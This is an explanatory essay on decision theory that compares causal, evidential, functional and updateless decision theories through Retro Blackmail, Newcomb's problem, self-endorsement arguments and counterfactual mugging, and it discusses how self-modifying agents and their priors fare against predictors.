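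The resistance is sometimes sensible. If an outsider patches the agent in a way nobody could foresee from its original code, the researcher releases the virus expecting payment, and the patched agent loses $150 million. The causal agent treats its own rewrite as if it came from outside, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma after the copying.

The researcher's advantage also depends on the agent knowing that her file is old. Suppose the agent expects a blackmailer but cannot tell whether she will use the old file or a fresh copy of its code. Against a fresh copy, a policy of refusing saves $100 million. Against the old file, if the virus is coming anyway, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Son-of-CDT therefore refuses if it thinks the chance of a fresh copy is above one in three. A researcher with the old file can make the same calculation, foresee the refusal and give up. The agent is then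 safe from her too, although it gave no weight to deterring her when it chose to refuse. She can regain her advantage by proving in her message that her file is old.

### Might the agent be the prediction?

A defender of CDT can accept the table of losses and still recommend the patch by arguing, as in the discussion of Evidential Blackmail, that the agent might be a copy the researcher is running to make her prediction. A simulation that knew it was a simulation might act differently from the real agent and spoil the prediction, so neither can know which it is. If the agent is the simulation, its choice *causes* what the researcher does.

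*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the payoffs in Newcomb's problem for an agent with even odds of being simulated. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore $499,500. With these stakes, a causal agent will take one box if its credence of being simulated is just over 1 in 1,001.

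The reply carries over to Retro Blackmail, but the agent needs a higher credence that it is in the simulation. If it is, applying the patch keeps the virus away and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent and the virus is coming, the patch costs $50 million. A causal agent therefore applies the patch if it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of being simulated. At even odds, the patch is worth $25 million to the agent, so it repairs itself for purely causal reasons.

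*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) builds a general defense of CDT on this idea. Neal argues that a predictor can be almost always right, say 99.99 percent of the time, only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. A choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and no general pattern would reveal that. If Neal is right, CDT recommends taking one box in the cases where taking both seems most foolish.

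Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. People who think such a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from their own experience that they are not simulated. Neal advises them to treat a forecast made by simulation like any other forecast, which for a causal agent means taking both boxes.

The reply also assumes that the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines an agent that cares only about itself, whether it is real or simulated. The predictor will shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so the simulated agent gains nothing from either choice, while the real one gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and starts out 99 percent sure that both versions will take both boxes. Taking one box is then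 worth $5,000 to it, and taking both is worth $5,500. By the same logic, a trading program that might be the simulation still has a reason to apply the patch if its goal is to grow a particular account, but not if its goal is to make money only for itself.

### When beliefs about one's own location are enough

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the reply extends. The "ex ante" in their title means "in advance", and the best ex ante policy is the one an agent would want to have committed to before the problem arose. They judge it evidentially, by how well things go given that the agent follows it. They then ask whether an agent could have self-locating beliefs (beliefs about where it is in the problem) under which CDT would permit that policy.

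The simplest extension is to a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent can picture the predictor tossing a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads she fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then give to being simulated. One rule divides the agent's credence evenly between heads and tails first, and gives 1 in 4. Another weights each situation the agent might be in by how often it expects to be in it, and gives 1 in 3. Either figure is more than enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

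In other problems the connection is less direct. Cooper and colleagues describe it with a *dependence function*, which gives the behavior of some other part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, for each policy the agent might follow. A policy assigns a probability to each act. Economists had already proved that CDT permits the best advance policy if the agent uses the counting rule and everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this result as follows.

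| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | The other party behaves as if it had run a fixed number of simulations of the agent, and CDT permits the best advance policy |
| Continuous | Models with more and more simulations approximate the problem, and some sequence of policies that CDT permits in them approaches the best advance policies |
| Differentiable | A broader version of the counting rule, which needs no simulations, makes CDT permit the best advance policy |
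| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT permit it |

"Reasonable" in the last row means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its act makes that copy's matching act more likely, and gives no credence to being in a situation that could not occur. Discontinuity is not unusual. As Neal notes, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes, so the predictor's behavior jumps as soon as the agent's probability of taking one box drops below 1.

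Even the positive results are weaker than they may seem, because CDT may "permit" several policies. It permits a policy if no act looks better to an agent that already expects to follow that policy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who must decide twice, with no memory of the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora defects. Each time, Theodora acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, and takes the majority choice from those simulations with probability 5/6.

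There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1 in 7 chance of being real. Her best advance policy is to cooperate about 88 percent of the time, which is worth about 2.19. CDT permits this policy, but it also permits always defecting, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36 percent of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy available. If Dorothea expects to defect, she has no causal reason to do anything else. The theorems show that a causal agent could settle on the best policy, but leave open whether it would.

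### Predictors who do not simulate

The researcher might never run the code, and instead prove what it will do or rely on how similar programs have behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even then, because the prediction is certain to match its act. Their broader counting rule allows for this, but the agent would have to give serious credence to being a step in a proof or a thought in somebody's mind. It is also easier to show that suitable beliefs exist than that a causal agent would or should hold them. An agent that is confident it is not a proof goes back to the table of losses, avoids the patch and pays.

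An appendix mentions a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. A causal agent facing this predictor would still prefer, at any time after its birth, to commit itself to taking both boxes, leaving aside any doubts it has about its own identity.

In one of Neal's main examples, which involve neither simulation nor genes, a town's residents descend from either Norwegians or Italians. The two groups differ in their food, their churches, the books they have read and perhaps their usual choice in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to library records, bowling scores or restaurant orders is right 80 percent of the time. The residents don't know how she does it and have no reason to suspect they are in a simulation. Neal thinks they should take both boxes, because that is better however her predictions are connected to their choices. The equivalent for a causal agent facing blackmail would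 be a researcher who blackmails it after seeing how a thousand similar programs responded. The agent would not repair itself against her, and Neal's reasoning implies that it doesn't need to.

The reply also doesn't help an agent that knows which of two correlated agents it is. Carlsmith describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies that each know who they are, because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or because somebody has changed one copy's values so that it wants paperclips instead of a flourishing world. Their choices may still be closely correlated, and Carlsmith thinks both should then cooperate if they have enough to gain, but under CDT both should defect.

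### How often would such cases arise?

People probably face such cases very rarely. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT but calls Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks it is possible, since statistical forecasts of the kind used in the town need no new technology. But he expects that nobody will ever run these experiments, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

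Programs are easier to predict, because others can copy their code. Besides blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers base their forecast on the design they wrote, the agent can't change that forecast by rewriting itself later.

Neither example comes with an estimate of how often such cases would occur. Retro Blackmail stipulates a perfect predictor, but a real copy of the agent's original code would become less informative as the agent learned new things. A researcher with a five-year-old copy would have to reconstruct five years of experience to know what the agent had become. Prediction would be easier if the agent had learned little since she got the copy, or if its response to threats did not depend on what it had learned.

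### Correlations that predate the agent

An agent could avoid Retro Blackmail if nobody kept its original code, but other correlations don't depend on a stored copy. Suppose two civilizations, too far apart ever to have influenced each other, each build an AI, and the two AIs reason in much the same way. Each must choose between cooperating and defecting before it can inspect the other. The resemblance already exists when either AI first runs, and neither can affect what the other will do by rewriting itself. If such agents exist anywhere, every CDT agent starts out with some correlations that predate its cut-off, however quickly it modifies itself.

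dxu, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, concludes that a causal agent has no real way to fix itself, because the fault is in what it starts with. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks of a causal agent as gradually ceasing to care about whatever it can no longer influence. He writes that becoming Son-of-CDT "stops further loss, but doesn't reverse past loss".

How much an agent loses in this way depends on what it values. An agent that wants money for itself has nothing to gain from anyone it will never meet. But if an agent cares what happens everywhere, and the universe is large enough, most of what it cares about may be in places it can't causally affect. It might still do some good there if it gave weight to the aims of similar agents in those places, and if this meant that they gave weight to its aims too. Son-of-CDT will never act on that reasoning, and if the reasoning is sound,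 it could lose more as a result than any blackmailer could demand.

Nobody knows whether such agents exist or what they want, and even if they do exist, the correlation might be weak. Carlsmith's most persuasive case involves two perfect copies of a deterministic program that receive identical inputs, so they write the same thing on their whiteboards even though they are light-years apart. He grants that even fairly minor differences in psychology could quickly break the link if the two were choosing playfully, but he thinks the important question is whether the link holds when something is at stake. Two AIs of independent origin would have much less in common than two copies. If they can inspect each other before choosing, Son-of-CDT can also do well without relying on resemblance, because its rewrite produced the code that the other AI inspects, and that code can influence how the other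 AI responds.

Committed causal decision theorists have the more basic objection that an agent's choice affects a distant program's output no more than it affects arithmetic, so an agent that ignores the resemblance gives up nothing it could have had. Neal similarly thinks that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in large elections, the correlation between people's choices gives a self-interested person no reason to cooperate or to vote. The number of distant agents matters only to someone who rejects this view, and for them the size of the agent's loss depends on facts about the universe that nobody is in a position to check.

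## Does wanting to replace itself show that a decision theory is mistaken?

Son-of-CDT permanently ignores forecasts that it cannot influence. This is right, and loses the agent nothing, if CDT is correct, but if CDT is wrong, it preserves an error that the agent will never want to correct. Some critics think CDT's own advice shows that the theory is wrong, because a causal agent that expects to face predictors wants to stop using CDT.

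### The argument from self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and object that CDT does not. They reason that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave as though one had made the commitment. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Choosing a decision procedure is a decision, so the correct decision theory applies to it.
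2. If an agent expects a predictor to scan its code, CDT advises it to install a procedure that takes one box.
3. If it is rational to install a procedure, it is rational to act as that procedure directs when the time comes.
4. According to CDT, taking one box when the time comes is irrational.
5. So if CDT were correct, taking one box would be both rational and irrational. CDT is therefore not correct.

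A parallel argument works against EDT, with Evidential Blackmail in place of Newcomb's problem.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which links the rationality of installing a procedure to the rationality of following it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT fails to endorse itself, but hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. That makes the dispute sound verbal, but they also give a more substantial argument. Parents would be glad to hear that their daughter was the kind of agent who gets rich in Newcomb's problem. It would be odd if they had reason to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse.

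### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the family anyway to get rid of the witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, and threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that what he does under its influence is rational. If that is right, premise 3 is false as a general rule.

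Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory instead, and he denies that being self-effacing shows a theory to be false. A causal decision theorist can likewise say that CDT may be the correct standard for judging acts even if it would be a mistake to build an agent that follows it.

This reply also explains why one-boxers end up richer. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's remark that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded." David Lewis similarly held that Newcomb's problem penalizes rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards everyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the very point in dispute.

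Parfit's case is less damaging if we restrict premise 3 to situations where others respond only to what the agent will do. Threats would be useless to the robber if the man were certain to refuse without the drug. A critic of CDT can say that the man needs the drug only because he would otherwise give in. A causal decision theorist will reply that giving in may be rational once the threat has been made.

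### A losing game for every theory

Some restriction is needed anyway, because no theory does best everywhere. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) shows how to build a problem against any given theory, which it calls XDT. The problem has two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT recommends. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one.

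One response is that XDT should recommend the transparent box, since its followers then do as well as they can. But followers of a rival theory could take the opaque box and do better, and it would be strange to call their choice a mistake. If it isn't a mistake, what is rational in a given situation depends on which theory a person already follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem, and the agent's beliefs are accurate. They admit that this definition is hard to make precise. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of one agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the original agent can never avoid it, while other agents can. The self-endorsement argument therefore relies on a notion of fairness that nobody has fully defined.

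### Planning around one's own later choices

An agent can be called inconsistent over time if it abandons its plans, but a causal agent never has to do that. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveler is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

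Under *sophisticated choice*, an agent starts from the last decision, works out what it will do there, and plans around that. A sophisticated causal agent knows that it will have no reason to pay once it is in the city. It never plans to pay, so it never breaks a plan, but it can't honestly promise to pay. Under *resolute choice*, an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if it would later prefer not to. If the driver's errors are equally likely in both directions, the resolute traveler loses $10,990 on average, while a sophisticated traveler who lies about paying loses $990,000.

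The sophisticated traveler is consistent, but she would still rewrite herself before meeting the driver if she could. Defenders of sophisticated choice can therefore deny the charge of inconsistency, but they still have to reject premise 3. Defenders of resolute choice accept something close to premise 3.

Meacham distinguishes two things that "binding oneself" might mean. An agent might have an extra option now that takes it straight to the outcome of a whole course of action, or it might have the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. He points out that only extra options help an agent that follows standard decision theory. A causal agent that became resolute by using willpower to act against its theory's later advice would no longer be following the theory.

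An agent that can't bind itself can do badly even without a predictor. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, over two minutes. The first piece is worth half a unit of utility to her, the second a quarter, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Whatever she does about the others, accepting each piece makes her better off, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

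Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Under this principle, Newcomb's problem would not count against CDT, because a causal agent that could bind itself before the prediction would take one box. Meacham rejects the principle. Even if it is sound, it does not apply to Retro Blackmail, where the agent can bind itself but declines to.

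### Self-recommendation

Soares and Fallenstein criticize CDT as "not self-recommending", a term they take from Skyrms (1982) and Meacham. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) turns this into a formal test. An agent must choose a decision theory before it knows which decision problem it will face. A theory's value in each possible problem is the utility of the option the agent would pick using it. A theory is self-recommending if, by its own standard, it is a permissible choice, and self-undermining otherwise.

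Ordinary expected utility theory passes. In the simplest case, learning which problem has arrived tells the agent nothing else about the world. The expected value of a theory is then an average, over the problems that might come up, of the expected utility of the option it picks, so no theory can do better than one that picks the best option in every problem.

Many rivals fail because they are self-undermining. These include Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, and nearly all the theories Pettigrew examines for people whose probabilities are imprecise. Several theories for people with no probabilities at all pass. *Choosing How to Choose*, a later paper by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, makes a narrower claim about risk-sensitive theories, which is that they undermine themselves for some ways of being uncertain about which decisions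 lie ahead.

Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. If it were, its verdicts about what is permissible would all be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gives the right verdicts.

This is weaker support for Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks, because Pettigrew's test leaves out the feature of Newcomb's problem that causes the trouble. His version of expected utility theory assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world, so it doesn't distinguish CDT from EDT. He also scores a theory only by the utility of the options it picks, and nobody in his set-up fills a box or sends a threat because of the theory the agent uses. When somebody does, a causal decision theorist can explain how it might be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts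 are all correct, because using it has bad effects beyond those of the acts it recommends.

### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want to replace CDT with functional decision theory (FDT), a version of logical decision theory. An FDT agent chooses as though it controlled every instance of its decision procedure. As far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems.

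Schwarz thinks the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) is plainly wrong. His critique, *On Functional Decision Theory*, grew out of his referee's report on a paper defending the theory. Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT tells them to refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this person has already received a threat and can no longer avoid receiving it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

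Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent is threatened. He thinks it is reasonable to count this, but says that it answers an engineer's question about which agent to build. Even an engineer who wants agents to refuse blackmail might not choose FDT, since she could give them CDT and make them vengeful enough to prefer refusing.

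In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He ends up much worse off than a CDT agent in the same position.

An FDT supporter could answer that if FDT advised such men to remain childless, most of them would never have been born. As in the blackmail case, the two sides disagree about whether to compare only the agents who actually face the choice. But the case does show that FDT goes beyond what a causal agent would install in itself. The father's choice is not an effect of anything the son does, so Son-of-CDT would remain childless. A causal agent's wish to rewrite itself counts against CDT only if premise 3 is true, and even then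 it is not an argument for FDT.

### Newcomb Insurance

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed challenges CDT with a two-stage problem. The agent first chooses between one box and two, as in Newcomb's problem, but the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only one box. Before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

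| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated causal agent works backward from the bet. It will bet that the predictor was right, as long as it thinks her accuracy exceeds 75 percent. It then takes one box if it thinks she more likely expected one, and two boxes if it thinks she more likely expected two. Either way, it would have made $50 more, whatever she predicted, by making the other box choice and betting that she was wrong.

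Ahmed criticizes the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that nobody should choose an act if they know that some alternative would have left them better off. He argues that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. CDT violates the rule for sequences, so causal decision theorists have no good reason to rely on it for single acts.

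Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like another person's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent that is about to pick a box can't also pick its later bet, so it doesn't matter that some combination of the two would pay more. If the agent made both choices at once, it would be right to compare the combinations.

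On this view, a plan can be worth installing although its later steps are not worth taking, which contradicts premise 3. Schwarz's version of CDT provides an example. An agent making the first choice has three stable states: settling on one box, which it expects to bring $125, settling on two, which it expects to bring $25, and remaining undecided, which is worth $75. Schwarz favors the best of these, so his agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and expects $125. If the agent instead chooses a whole plan in advance, and can also toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee, the only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against her, which is worth $75. A causal agent can therefore want to bind itself to a plan even though it would expect more money if it were unable to bind itself.

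### Instability and the predictor

Neal (2026) doubts that ordinary methods of prediction could produce Newcomb Insurance. A causal agent choosing between the two plans that bet against the predictor can't settle on either. The more it leans toward taking two boxes, the more it thinks the predictor expected that, which favors taking one box, and leaning toward one box favors taking two for the same reason.

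Neal imagines a display showing the participant's current choice, a button that switches it, and a timer that runs out at a moment the participant can't foresee. The participant keeps pressing the button, so the final choice is effectively random. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor expected one box. The participant is indifferent when 175*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 75, which gives *p* = 1/2. At that value, if the final choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor is right only half the time. But the problem requires her to be right more than 75 percent of the time, because otherwise betting on her would make no sense.

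To predict such a participant, she would have to simulate all their thoughts, so the participant might be the simulation. In that case, Neal calculates, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box and betting that she was right, for close to $125, and the agent has no reason to abandon the plan at the second stage. Neal questions whether any simulation could stay accurate through so much wavering. This doubt is weaker for a deterministic program, because anyone with its code and inputs could reproduce the wavering exactly.

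Causal decision theorists can also use Neal's account of prediction to resist the self-endorsement argument without denying premise 3. If the predictor simulates the agent, CDT may already recommend taking one box, in which case premise 4 fails. If she relies on library records or restaurant orders, her forecast would not change if the agent rewrote itself, so premise 2 fails. Both premises can still hold if she reads the agent's code and proves what it will do.

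### Too many stable theories

Even if we accept premise 3 and discard every theory that recommends its own replacement, the remaining theories conflict. Pettigrew notes that a theory that permits every available option recommends itself, though nobody thinks it is correct.

The successors of causal agents are a less trivial example. Suppose one causal agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and another at 8, and a predictor scans both at 7:30. At nine, the first takes one box and the second takes both. Each will always use the time of its own rewrite as its cut-off and would regard the other's cut-off as a mistake, yet at most one of them is choosing correctly. EDT's successor is equally stable, and it disagrees with both of them about a scan at six. UDT, which is stable under suitable assumptions, adds further candidates, because updateless agents with different priors can each prefer to keep their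 own.

Choosing among stable theories therefore requires another standard. Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging theories by the utility that agents obtain in fair problems, but concede that they don't know what it would mean, formally, for a decision theory to be optimal. Without an agreed standard, an agent's unwillingness to change its theory is not evidence that the theory is worth keeping.

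## What does an updateless agent commit itself to?

Causal and evidential agents can repair some of their weaknesses by rewriting themselves, but how much they repair depends on when they do it. An updateless agent doesn't depend on timing in this way, because it scores whole policies by its prior, counting everything correlated with a policy, whether or not the policy causes it. So it takes one box however early the predictor scanned it, and it refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail even though the researcher has only its original code. It acts as though it had made every commitment that looked worthwhile in advance. Its prior determines which commitments those are, and some require it to give money away after any chance of a return has gone.

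### Keeping plans without making them

Philosophers came to this idea through agents who stick to their plans. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne devised a case in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of apple. They kept standard decision theory and blamed Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself. Meacham cites David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) as one of several proposals under which Eve must stop at a certain piece if she planned beforehand to stop there. These proposals help only people who have made a plan or commitment.

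Meacham offers a rule that gives Eve the benefit of binding herself without the ability. Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset. It needs no plan, because it can work out the answer when the choice arrives. Let *S* be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent follows a strategy that maximizes

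Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, iu(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gave to *w*, and ic(*w* : *S*) is its initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows *S*. Causal and evidential decision theorists can each interpret that supposition in their own way. On the causal interpretation, the agent still takes both boxes if the predictor made her forecast before it was born.

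The rule has odd results of its own. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Under the rule, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and each strategy is scored as if she were certain to follow it to the end. This is less of a worry for a program whose later acts will reliably come from the same calculation.

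Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached a similar rule by treating the agent as a program that takes one input, a string of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program as a part. The agent's program returns the same output everywhere the world runs it on the same input, including inside a predictor's simulation. The agent picks the output that makes the whole world-program turn out best. Since it may not know which program the world is, it weights the candidates by fixed probabilities. The agent uses a new input to identify which question it has to answer, but not to rule out any candidate. This proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

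### One act or a whole policy

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give formulas for two versions of the theory. In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one act at a time. Let *p* be its prior and π its policy. On making observation *o*, it chooses the act *a* that maximizes

Eₚ[U | π(*o*) = *a*].

This is the expected utility, according to the prior, of being an agent that responds to *o* with *a*. An evidential agent would also take into account that it has observed *o*.

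An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button. She then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise, and it knows these rules throughout.

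Suppose the agent's prior treats the two rounds as independent and assigns probability *g* to the agent pressing green in the other round. Green is then worth 10*g* and red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so the agent presses red whenever *g* is below one third. If its prior is this pessimistic about both rounds, it presses red twice and gets $5 when it could have had $10. The problem would not arise if the two rounds looked identical to the agent, because it would then be choosing a single response for both.

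Dai noticed this kind of failure and corrected it in 2010. In the new version, UDT 1.1, the agent adopts the policy π that maximizes

Eₚ[U | the agent's policy is π],

and then does whatever π assigns to its observation. In the button problem, it compares four policies worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that this calculation does not depend on any input. The agent can do it once, remember the result, and never calculate an expected utility again. Its first calculation commits it to a response in every situation it might face.

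This is nearly the formula for an evidential agent's successor. But the successor scores policies by the beliefs the agent held when it rewrote itself, while a UDT 1.1 agent uses its original prior.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging shows most clearly what an agent can lose by making such a commitment. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presented the problem with stakes of $100 and $10,000, and Demski and colleagues use smaller sums. Omega, a predictor who is always honest and always right, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100 only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

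An agent that updates on the result refuses, because paying costs $10 and brings in nothing. An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked before the toss. If its prior for heads is *h*, a policy of paying is worth

100(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 100 − 110*h*

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy if *h* is below 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the prior is 0.5, paying is worth 100 − 55 = $45, so the agent hands over its $10. If the prior is 0.95, paying is worth 100 − 104.50 = −$4.50, so the agent keeps its money.

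Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. Dai writes the problem as a short computer program and requires only that paying make a favorable forecast sufficiently more likely. With a fair coin and the smaller stakes, being willing to pay costs $5 on average. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of a reward on tails is worth 50 cents, so it is worthwhile if it adds more than 10 points.

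Some readers of Nesov's post thought it absurd to pay, because the coin has already landed and the game will not be repeated. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, if there are any, so readers can't suppose that another version of the agent is collecting the reward. One reader defended paying by imagining the other outcome, in which Omega says she would have handed over the reward but foresaw that the agent would have refused to pay. The agent would then wish it had been the kind that pays, and it can be that kind only if it pays when asked.

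The two sides disagree about whether an outcome should count in a choice once the agent knows it didn't happen. An updateless agent counts it, with the weight its prior gave it. This can guarantee a profit. Suppose that however a coin lands, Omega asks for $10 and then gives $100 to an agent that would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays makes $90 either way. An agent that updates sees each time that its payment can't affect its reward, so it refuses and gets nothing. In Nesov's version, paying is a gamble, and an agent that sees heads knows it has lost.

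Updateless agents also carry out threats. Demski and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction, the strategy of deterring an attack by threatening to retaliate. Once an attack has come, retaliating only leaves the agent worse off, so causal and evidential agents would not do it, and an enemy who knows this has no reason to fear them. An updateless agent retaliates if, according to its prior, the threat was worth making, even though the attack is evidence that the threat was never going to work on this enemy.

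### Same evidence, different priors

Two updateless agents want only money. One has a prior of 0.5 for heads and the other has 0.95. Both see the coin land heads, and Omega asks each for $10. The first agent pays and the second refuses.

The two agents agree on how the coin landed, what Omega's rules are and how much a dollar is worth. If they updated, both would be certain of heads and both would refuse, so their earlier difference of opinion would no longer matter. Because they don't update, that difference still determines what they do. Learning more about how the coin landed can't make them act alike, because they already agree on that.

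The prior also has to cover which predictors the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of the two, and its prior probability of meeting No-mega is *q*. With the smaller stakes and a No-mega who pays $100, a disposition to pay is worth 45(1 − *q*) and a disposition to refuse is worth 100*q*. Refusing is better if *q* is above 9/29, or about 31 percent. An updateless agent that started with *q* at 40 percent will refuse Omega, even though it can see that she is not No-mega.

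An agent's opinions may have changed many times before it meets Omega, so it matters which of them count as its prior. MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, raises this question with an urn containing one marble. If the marble is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, she gives 1,000 units to an agent that would have paid. Because the stakes are equal, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of blue is below one half. An agent that thought blue was 40 percent likely last year and 60 percent likely last month should therefore pay if its prior is last year's probability, but refuse if its prior is last month's.

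The formulas contain the prior but do not specify where it comes from. Meacham considers three candidates for his own rule:

- the first credences the agent actually had, which seem an arbitrary choice;
- its "ur-priors", the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, which he finds more attractive;
- the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Some philosophers hold that everyone ought to have the same ur-priors. If they are right, the two agents with different priors for the same coin can't both be ideal. Others think that ur-priors can reasonably differ, in which case two faultless agents could act differently forever. In practice, an actual program's ur-priors are whatever probabilities it uses to score its policies.

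An updateless agent treats as settled anything its prior makes certain or rules out. Meacham notes that an evidential agent whose initial credences already settle what the boxes contain in Newcomb's problem will take both boxes, even if it can bind itself. An updateless agent with such a prior would do the same, because it gives no weight to worlds in which the boxes contain something else and so sees nothing to gain from leaving the $1,000 behind.

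### Learning without updating

An updateless agent can still act on what it learns, because a fixed policy can prescribe different acts in different circumstances, as the hiker's policy does. One reader of Nesov's post made this point in reply to another, who thought that the essence of UDT was to set a policy now and never update it.

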